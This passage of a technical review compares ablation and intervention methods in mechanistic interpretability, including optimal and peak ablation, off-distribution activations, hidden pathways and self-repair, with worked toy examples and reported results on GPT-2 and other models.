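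We can compare the methods using the made-up head that signals whether a subject is plural. Its output n is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, "are" leads "is" by 2n, and three-quarters of subjects are singular. If the model chooses only between these two verbs, the average KL divergences are as follows.

| Replacement | Value of n | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | −0.40 | 0.253 |
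| Mean | −0.5 | 0.258 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.328 |
| Resample | −1 or 1 | 0.571 |

The original model gives "are" a probability of 88% after a plural subject and 12% after a singular one. Setting n to −0.40 makes the probability 31% in every sentence, which is the original model's average over all the sentences. Setting n to its mean works almost as well here, but more than half of the loss from resampling n comes from spoofing.

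Spirtes and Scheines recommended reporting the full range of effects that an ambiguous manipulation could have. For total ablations, the optimal loss is the lower end of that range. A high optimal loss is therefore a strong result, because every other total ablation would do at least as much damage, while a low one shows only that some replacement does little damage. Experimenters have to search for the optimal constant, and an incomplete search makes the reported loss too high.

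Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as the unique answer to their question, but more than one constant can achieve the lowest loss. In the earlier network whose output is (a − 5)², the component always outputs 4 or 6, and replacing its output with either value on every input causes no loss. If the network had a second output that depended on whether a was above 5, optimal ablation would be an ambiguous manipulation too, because the two constants would affect that output differently and the loss on the first output would give no reason to prefer one.

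Optimal ablation also can't always remove spoofing completely. Suppose every possible activation in the two-input classifier makes the network give one label a probability of 1. No constant would then produce the sensible 50–50 answer, so the optimal loss would be infinite, although deletion accounts for only 0.69. Li and Janson acknowledge that components with strong and exact information may have no value that works as a compromise between inputs.

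### Finding the constant

Li and Janson start from the component's average activation and adjust it by gradient descent to lower the loss. For an attention head, they adjust the 64 numbers that the head computes before a fixed matrix expands them to 768. This restricts the constant to directions the head can write to.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives an approximate formula for a component that outputs a single number:

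c* = (Σ h_s A_s) / (Σ h_s) − (Σ g_s) / (Σ h_s).

Here A_s is the activation on input s, g_s is the slope of the loss at that activation, and h_s is the curvature of the loss there, or how quickly the slope changes. The formula comes from treating the loss on each input as a parabola and finding the constant that minimises the total loss. Its first term is an average of the activations, weighted towards inputs where the loss curves more sharply. The second term corrects for any slope.

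If the loss measures distance from the original predictions, its slope is zero at the original activation, because the distance is smallest there. If the curvature is also the same on every input, the formula gives the ordinary mean, which is the value used in mean ablation. Similarly, Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal for squared error when the output is linear in the activation and the strength of the response is unrelated to the activation. They expect the mean to be a poor choice in most networks, whose responses are far from linear.

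*Causal Mechanism Reduction* uses the formula for pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing parts of it. The method replaces the units with the lowest predicted loss with their best constants. The least harmful value is clearly the right choice here, because the constant becomes part of the smaller network.

### Results on the IOI task

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time, on IOI prompts. For each method, the table gives the average loss gap, the ratio of the optimal gap to the method's gap for the median component, and how closely the method's ranking of components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

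| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, a better constant removes two-thirds of the loss from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the loss from zero ablation. Li and Janson conclude that the older methods mostly measure spoofing.

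They also see the correlation of 0.907 as support for their method, because they consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier measure of deletion. But the correlation is better evidence about the order of the components than about the size of their effects. The two gaps are similar for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is about eight times the average optimal gap, so a minority of components must have much larger losses under counterfactual ablation. This may be because their activations on the paired prompts support other names.

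The differences are also large for circuits. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections and searched for the best circuits under each kind of ablation. At 1,000 connections, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The proof makes the advantage over mean and resample ablation unsurprising, but it doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacements can depend on the input. Optimal ablation had the lowest loss even though each of its constants was the same at every token position, while the other replacements varied by position.

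The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand looks better under optimal ablation too. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, whereas with the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the hand-found circuit should score well on a good measure, because it came from a detailed study of how the model does the task. But fitted constants might also narrow the gap by making up for parts that the circuit lacks.

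Fitting so many constants might amount to training the network to do the task. Li and Janson checked this by fitting constants for random circuits of 400 to 500 connections. The average loss was 2.723, compared with 0.176 for an optimised circuit. They stopped fitting early to save time, but a smaller test suggested that longer fitting would not help the random circuits much. Constants alone evidently can't make arbitrary parts of GPT-2 small solve the task.

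Li and Janson also applied the idea to causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a factual prompt and then restores one part of the network. In GPT-2 XL, they replaced the subject's word vectors with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the final token then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. The peak was higher partly because they chose the constant for each part to make the restored run as accurate as possible. That choice would also tend to raise the scores of unimportant layers, yet the average recovery around layers 15 to 23 was only 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

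### What the optimum depends on

The best constant depends on the task. If the made-up head processed only plural subjects, the optimal value of n would be 1 and the loss would be zero, because the head would give the same output on every sentence. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the optimal value would be 0. A low optimal loss therefore shows that the model's performance doesn't depend on how the component's output varies across these inputs, but it may still depend on the constant part of that output.

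The best replacement value also depends on the loss. Li and Janson compare the ablated model with the original model's predictions, not with the correct answers. Some parts of a model may reduce its accuracy on one task while improving it elsewhere, so a circuit that leaves them out could beat the full model when scored on correct answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, includes optimal ablation but fits the constants to the correct answers. For the made-up head, this would change the optimal n from −0.40 to −0.55, because a quarter of the correct answers are "are", while the original model gives "are" an average probability of 31%.

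The best constant for one component can also depend on which others the experimenter ablates. Suppose two components are both 1 on half of all inputs and both −1 on the rest, and the network outputs their product, which is always 1. If the experimenter ablates only one component, the constant 0 minimizes squared error, with a loss of 1. Using 0 for both also gives a loss of 1. But if the experimenter chooses the constants together, setting both to 1 causes no loss, so the pair appears unnecessary even though each component appears necessary when ablated alone.

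Li and Janson therefore fit new constants for each circuit they evaluate. This is too slow for search methods that test thousands of candidate circuits one after another, so they developed a method that searches for the circuit and the constants at the same time. *MIB* instead fits a constant for each component separately and reuses it throughout the search. This is faster, but as the example shows, constants fitted separately may not be the best combination.

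### Low loss without an idle component

The optimal constant may be a value that the component never produces, such as −0.40 for the made-up head. Li and Janson reply that almost any replacement takes a network off-distribution, because the activations in a layer nearly determine one another. They care whether later components respond as usual. But their measure tests this only through the output, so it can't show whether the network reached the same output by its usual steps.

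They acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The backup name movers in the IOI task give some reason for doubt. The main name movers do the copying in the intact network, but a researcher who looked only for the smallest loss would see little sign of this because the backups can take over.

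A network can compensate for an ablation even if no backup switches on. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a later component may already oppose an earlier one in the intact network. Removing the earlier component then removes the opposition too, so the net loss understates what the earlier component contributed. A single replacement value can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because both reduce the loss, but seeing how the later component responds to several values might. Optimal ablation may make the problem worse, since it selects the value the rest of the network handles best. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by scoring each head in the intact network and again with other heads already ablated.

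Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested optimal ablation directly in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by checking whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. They fitted optimal constants for everything outside the hand-found circuit, and the circuit then agreed with the model on almost every prompt that the model got right. But it reproduced only 10.0% of the model's errors and, because the test allows only two answers, chose the right name on the other 90%. The circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors under mean ablation and 40.6% under resample ablation.

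The constants had been fitted to the model's own predictions, including its mistakes, but the model makes so few mistakes on this task that they have little effect on the average loss. Resampling isn't clearly better, because it also reduced agreement to 91.2% on the prompts that the model got right, and some of the errors it reproduced may have come from this general loss of accuracy. The averages also had an advantage in this comparison, because they could vary by sentence template and position, while each optimal constant was the same everywhere.

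Using mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 outputs that had been omitted from the circuit, each from a particular head at a particular position in the sentence. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Omitting these outputs had barely affected task performance, but they helped determine which mistakes the model made.

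Results were mixed on filling in variable names in Python documentation, where the model is wrong on 35% of prompts. For the hand-found circuit, changing from averages to optimal constants raised agreement on the model's errors from 35.8% to 42.5% and also raised agreement on its correct answers. For one automatically found circuit, the same change lowered agreement on errors from 53.3% to 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low KL divergence doesn't ensure that a circuit reproduces the model's errors.

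### Peak ablation

Peak ablation, a rival proposal, also aims to remove information without adding anything misleading, but it chooses the replacement value using only the component's own activations. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suggest that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that its activation moves away from this default when it detects something. Their method sorts a neuron's activations into narrow ranges and uses the middle of the most common range as the replacement.

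They tested this by ablating randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four models. With half of these neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Resampling reduced it to 27.0% or less, but the replacement values came from random or machine-generated text, so we can infer little from this about resampling from similar prompts.

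Peak ablation did the least damage in most cases. In an image model, however, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were within the variation between runs. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peak ablation was slightly better with half the neurons ablated. With 90% ablated it was worse, with an accuracy of 6.4% compared with 10.5% for mean ablation and 11.2% for zero ablation. Pochinkov and colleagues note that most neurons have activations centred on zero, which explains why the three values often give similar results.

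Using the most common value makes sense if it means "nothing to report". But in the made-up head, the most common value is −1, which means "singular". Peak ablation would therefore make the model treat every subject as singular, giving a loss of 0.381, which is worse than using the mean or zero. Although each neuron often takes its most common value, many neurons may rarely do so at the same time. Pochinkov and colleagues did not compare their method with optimal ablation.

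### Requiring more than one harmless value

Neither proposal has become standard. Li and Subramani mention optimal ablation and call zero an arbitrary value, but use zeros and averages in their own tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation and acknowledges Redwood Research's objections to it. In early experiments, the researchers found even part of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy, and they argue that using averages instead reduces faithfulness only slightly.

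Some recent work takes the opposite approach to optimal ablation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights into small parts and counts a part as fully unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same however much the part is ablated, from not at all to completely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same standard to a language model and adds that it should hold for any combination of unimportant parts. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the method samples the amounts at random.

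Under optimal ablation, a component looks unimportant if a single replacement is harmless, whereas this standard requires a whole range of replacements to be harmless. If the same idea is applied to activations in the earlier network that outputs (a − 5)², gradually reducing the component's activation from 4 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 25. The component would therefore count as important, even though its optimal loss is zero and the network needs no information from it about the input.

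## When does an off-distribution activation give a false account of the mechanism?

An ablation result can be true even though almost any replacement puts the network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. An intervention with an unnatural activation can show that changing a component is enough to change the model's answer, but it may be poor evidence of how the model normally reaches that answer.

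### Combining parts of natural activations

Researchers often replace only part of an activation, taking the new part from another input. The result can be off-distribution even if both original activations are natural. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first number of the first activation into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further than the furthest natural activation.

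Grant and colleagues prove that swapping numbers is always safe only if the natural activations include every combination of the values the numbers take. The made-up head that signals whether a subject is plural and whether it is a person meets this condition if all four combinations occur, but two neurons whose activations lie on a circle do not.

They then measured how far three common methods move activations in language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between a component's average activations in two conditions. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from its features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction or directions to swap between inputs by training on examples of how the answer should change.

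For each of the three methods, Grant and colleagues calculated the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations, which is the smallest average distance the points in one collection must move to turn it into the other. It was always larger than the distance between two collections of natural activations, even for the autoencoder, where the researchers only rebuilt the activations and didn't deliberately change any feature. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because some of the movement may not affect the rest of the network.

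### Changes that later layers ignore

Suppose the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and an intervention adds an unnatural vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the intervention doesn't affect any later step. For example, if a later layer uses only the sum of two numbers, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 doesn't change its output. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless. Claims about the layer's output still hold, but a claim about what each of the two numbers contributes to the sum would be wrong.

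The same reasoning applies to everything after the intervention. An unnatural activation may change an intermediate layer without changing the answer. That change is a problem for claims about the intermediate layer, but not for claims about the answer.

A combination of values can also be unnatural without affecting the network's output. Grant and colleagues describe two variables that rise and fall together, where later layers use only the sign of the second. Copying a low positive value of the second variable into an input where the first is high creates a pair that never occurs naturally. The sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change, and the unnatural pair doesn't undermine the claim that only the sign matters. Researchers may even want to create such pairs, because testing whether a difference affects the output requires introducing that difference.

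### Pathways that natural inputs never use

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer after an intervention. In their example, an activation of four numbers feeds three later units, each of which outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold. The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs, and a researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes.

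| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention changes the answer both times. For the first B input, it does so only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The researcher could correctly claim that adding the difference is enough to produce the answer A, but not that the network normally recognises A in this way.

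The second B input is harder to judge because unit 1 has exactly the value it has on a natural A input. However, the unit would not pass its threshold without the fourth number in the activation, which is zero on both A inputs. Checking whether each unit stays within its usual range would not reveal that the network reached this value in an unusual way.

Grant and colleagues propose checking such cases by moving the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. The answer then returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. But in this example the nearest average is the midpoint between the two A inputs, and the network answers B there too. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, as with mean ablation, so the check doesn't show what the network would do with a genuine A activation.

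An intervention may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a signal from the surrounding context to the example. After the intervention on the first B input, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Natural inputs would need a signal above 1.25 to produce C (calculated from the paper's weights). A researcher who tested only weak signals would see the expected answer every time. Testing a limited set of contexts cannot fully establish that the intervention changes A to B or B to A and nothing else.

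### How a direction can seem to carry a signal

A search for the direction that carries a signal can find one that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network that simply copies its input. It turns the input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

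The first hidden number, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero, which makes it dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Patching along a direction replaces an activation's component in that direction with the component from another run and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches from a run on 5, along the direction that raises h₁ and h₂ equally. The activation is (1, 0, 1) on input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on input 5. The patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 0 + 4 + 1 = 5.

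The output is the same as if the researcher had changed the input to 5, although h₃ is still 1. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have no effect, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is zero in both runs. The combined direction differs between inputs only because of h₁, and affects the output only because of h₂. The experiment shows that moving along this direction can control the output, but not that the network sends its input along this direction.

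Makelov and colleagues expected the same thing to happen in the MLPs of real language models. An MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Activations may still differ between inputs along many of these disconnected directions.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI task, where the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find two directions that would reverse the signal. One was in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, and the other was in the residual stream after the same layer. The MLP comes between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The table shows what happened when Makelov and colleagues copied activations along each direction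 from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order. A fall of 100% in the logit difference would remove the model's average preference for the right name.

| What they copied | Fall in logit difference | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
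| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but copying a single direction of it removed almost half of that preference. When the disconnected part of each direction was removed, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept most of its own. These results support the claim that the residual stream carries the signal and count against the claim that the MLP does.

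The MLP may contain two opposite copies of the signal that normally cancel, and the patch may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it implausible as a general explanation. They expect to find such a direction in almost every MLP between two components that communicate, and it would be odd for all these MLPs to compute a signal and then cancel it.

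They found similar directions for factual recall and linked them to a method for editing facts with a small change to a model's weights. Such an edit may work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore shows that changing those weights can change the model's answer, but not that the weights stored the original fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions are a real part of how a network represents information, and that the test for an illusion can wrongly reject a direction that the network uses.

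The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether patching along the rest still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to h₃, which does carry the signal in the copying network. Part of this direction is disconnected too, because raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. By their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along the remaining part raises the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the full change. The test would therefore classify h₃ as an illusion.

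Their result depends on the length of the vector used for patching. This length is normally 1, but the part that remains after the removal is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes the test, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss of effect even larger. The illusory direction then passes as well, because the output of this network depends on only one direction, and removing the disconnected part of almost any other direction leaves that one. The test therefore can't identify the illusion in the copying network with either calculation. It is more likely to do so in GPT-2, where the output of an MLP has 768 dimensions.

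Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that carries a signal will often have a disconnected part, because natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore. Finding a disconnected part is therefore not enough to call the direction illusory. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels are partly artificial in the copying network, since rotating its three hidden numbers can make the illusory direction take the place of h₃. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's hidden numbers with the residual stream, and these are separate parts of the model.

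The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and warn that the logit difference can exaggerate small changes. For example, it would halve if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. But on this task, GPT-2 small typically starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name over the other one, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

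The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

On the IOI task, Wu and colleagues obtained almost the same measurements as Makelov and colleagues. Wu's group changed 4% of answers with a direction in the MLP and about 70% with one in the residual stream, and concludes that the MLP contains hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups therefore agree about what the MLP does in ordinary runs. They still disagree about what to call a direction that can influence the answer but normally doesn't.

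### Planting a hidden pathway

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway, so it is hard to evaluate methods for detecting such interventions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem by planting the hidden pathways. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, reports 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

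Liu and Chen used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit stays at zero until a later layer's input goes further in some direction than it does on any of the test prompts, so the units don't affect normal answers. When an intervention gives the intended answer, they can switch the planted units off. If the answer then changes back, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

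On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so using distance from natural activations to detect them did worse than chance. Two measures of distance had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random wrong-mechanism success than to a random genuine one, and chance is 0.5. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one.

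Their own test instead repeats the intervention while keeping each neuron in later layers within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If this removes much of the model's preference for the answer, the intervention probably depended on unusual activity. A second version first moves each layer's activation towards similar natural ones, then limits the individual neurons. The table gives the range of scores across the four models.

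| Planted pathway | Task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Limiting each neuron | Moving, then limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some units leave their natural range | he/she | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Some units leave their natural range | is/are | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Every unit stays in range | he/she | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Every unit stays in range | is/are | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

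The high scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because Liu and Chen designed those pathways to push units outside their natural range, which is what the test detects. They describe these pathways as a sanity check. The other pathways spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each neuron within its usual range, so only the combination of activations is unnatural. The second version of the test often helps with these, but no method was reliable for Qwen on the "he" or "she" task.

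The experiment also shows that training an intervention can make the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly from those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen. DAS is trained to find any direction that produces the intended answer, so it can bypass the model's normal mechanism if another is easier to use. A high success rate is therefore evidence that a direction can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it.

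### How often does this happen in unmodified models?

Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but they don't show how common hidden pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the first version of their test to the original models. They measured the share of successful interventions in which limiting the later neurons removed more than a typical preference for the right answer. For whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

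They also ran a version of DAS that excluded the direction found by ordinary DAS and the directions in which activations vary most. If this search still succeeds, it may have found a hidden pathway, or the model's normal signal may extend into the remaining directions. In Pythia 6.9B, with only one of the main directions of variation excluded, the search succeeded 2,232 times, and the test flagged none of these successes. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can spread across many directions.

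The result was different in Qwen. On the "is" or "are" task, the test flagged 49 of 154 successes with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded, about 30% in each case. All of these interventions were at the last token of the prompt, where the test flagged no whole-activation patches. They pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range instead of activating silent ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because they can't confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism without planted pathways to check against.

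The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against unusual activity in individual neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of the successes that came through the wrong mechanism when units went outside their natural range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway that ran entirely through attention heads.

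Some of the exact figures did not reproduce when Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware. The number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the score for limiting each neuron fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### When later layers hide a component's role

Hidden pathways can make a component seem to do something it doesn't normally do. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablation, can instead make an important component seem unimportant.

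McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. One was the layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit. The other was how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer and let the rest of the network respond. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output.

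There were two reasons for this. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before, as layer 20 did in McGrath and colleagues' examples after they ablated an earlier attention layer. Some late MLPs also normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. The balance between these responses depended on the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs, and the layer's direct contribution predicted 92% of the variation in that response.

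An ablation alone can't distinguish a component whose output is always cancelled from one whose output is replaced when it is removed. In a simple model, one component outputs u and a later component adds its own output. If the later component always cancels the first, the total is zero with or without the ablation. If the later component normally outputs nothing but supplies u when the first is ablated, the total is u either way. The measured effect is zero in both cases. This is accurate in the first case, but misleading in the second, where the ablated component normally supplies the whole total.

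As in Redwood Research's dropout example, a null result shows only that the model can perform the task without the component. McGrath and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components. Because the compensation was incomplete in their model, ranking components by ablation effect would still be informative, but it could place an important component too low.

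McGrath and colleagues observed self-repair even though they used resampling. It isn't clear why a network would learn to compensate for damage that never happens in normal use. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would reward networks that can work without it.

Self-repair also complicates Liu and Chen's test. The test forces later neurons into their natural range, and the layers after those neurons may respond to this intervention. The measured loss of preference may therefore differ from what the unusual activity contributed.

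### Removing words from an input

A similar problem affects methods that explain a model's prediction by deleting or changing parts of its input. Liu and Chen cite earlier work on this problem by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021). Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive, and a researcher deletes one word to see whether the prediction depends on it. If the deletion makes the sentence ungrammatical, the prediction may change because the sentence is strange, even if the model made little use of the word.

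The experiment still shows how the model responds to the shorter sentence, but it may not show that the original prediction relied on the missing word. Although deleting a word makes the input unnatural, it avoids the failure of positivity that patching causes, because the network computes every activation from the same altered input.

### Keeping altered activations natural

One remedy is to train interventions to produce more natural activations. Grant and colleagues do this for DAS with the counterfactual latent loss, which compares each altered activation with a target. The target is the average of natural activations on inputs where the variables already have the intended values. To change the subject of a sentence to a plural person, for example, the target could be the average activation on "The managers", "The teachers" and similar subjects. If ĥ is the altered activation and c is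 the target, the loss is

½ × (distance between ĥ and c)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of ĥ and c).

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so minimising the loss brings ĥ closer to c in both position and direction. Grant and colleagues added a small amount of this loss to the usual DAS training on a model with 7 billion parameters. The altered activations became more natural, and the intervention remained as accurate.

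They also tried a modified version in place of the usual training on a small network with ten artificial classes. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy remained above 99%. The modified version also worked better when they applied the learned directions to classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes, but the runs used three different kinds of training, so distance may not have been the cause.

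Grant and colleagues emphasise that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that an intervention avoids hidden pathways. The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and its target is an average that may not be natural itself. Liu and Chen also found that successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

The same concern applies to projecting an altered activation onto a learned manifold, which means moving it to a nearby point in the region where natural activations lie. Liu and Chen describe a method by Luo and colleagues (2026) that learns this region with a diffusion model. Liu and Chen didn't test the method, but they note that it considers only the activation at the point of intervention. An activation can be natural there and still be inconsistent with the input or the rest of the network.

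Liu and Chen instead penalise DAS when later layers have unusual activations. They tested this on GPT-2 with planted pathways of the more visible kind. On the "he" or "she" task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that came mainly from the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could usually find the model's normal mechanism when the penalty steered it away from the easier planted pathways.

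The penalty was much less effective when DAS could not use the directions that carry the normal signal. It reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of those that remained still came mainly from the planted pathways. Even with the penalty, a success in such a restricted search is weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction DAS found.

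## Which population of inputs does an ablation effect describe?

The effect of mean or resample ablation depends on two collections of inputs: the evaluation distribution, D, on which the experimenter tests the model, and the reference distribution, R, which supplies the replacement activations. If the experimenter draws from the two independently, the effect of resampling component A is

effect(D, R) = average over x from D and x′ from R of [ m(M(x)) − m(M_A(x, A(x′))) ].

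The made-up head that signals whether a subject is plural shows how much each choice can matter. Let the metric be the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one, and suppose this lead is 2 on every sentence. As before, copying in the head's output from a sentence whose subject has the same grammatical number changes nothing, while copying it from a sentence whose subject has the other number lowers the lead by 4. The table shows the average drop for different sets of sentences.

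| Test sentences | Reference 25% plural | Reference 50% plural | Reference 100% plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% plural | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100% plural | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Mean ablation gives the same figures because the metric changes in proportion to the head's output. A researcher who used only plural sentences for both the reference and the test would find that the head has no effect on the verb. Another who tested the same sentences with a mostly singular reference would find a drop of 3.

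The result can also depend on how test inputs are paired with reference inputs. Suppose both collections are half plural. Independent draws give a drop of 2, but pairing each sentence with one of the opposite grammatical number gives 4, and pairing it with one of the same number gives 0. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a component's importance as a random variable that depends on the joint distribution of test inputs and replacement sources, rather than as a fixed property of the component. They calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that it varied widely between prompts.

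### The same instruction in two populations

The cholesterol example has the same structure. If people reach Medium total cholesterol through the natural mixture of HDL and LDL, their rate of heart disease is 0.61, compared with 0.48 in the whole population. Spirtes and Scheines assume that HDL is high in 20% of people. Suppose that in a second population it is high in 60%, while LDL is still high in 40% and each combination carries the same risk as before. Medium cholesterol now usually means high HDL, and the rate of heart disease at Medium is

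(0.36 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.8) / 0.52 ≈ 0.32.

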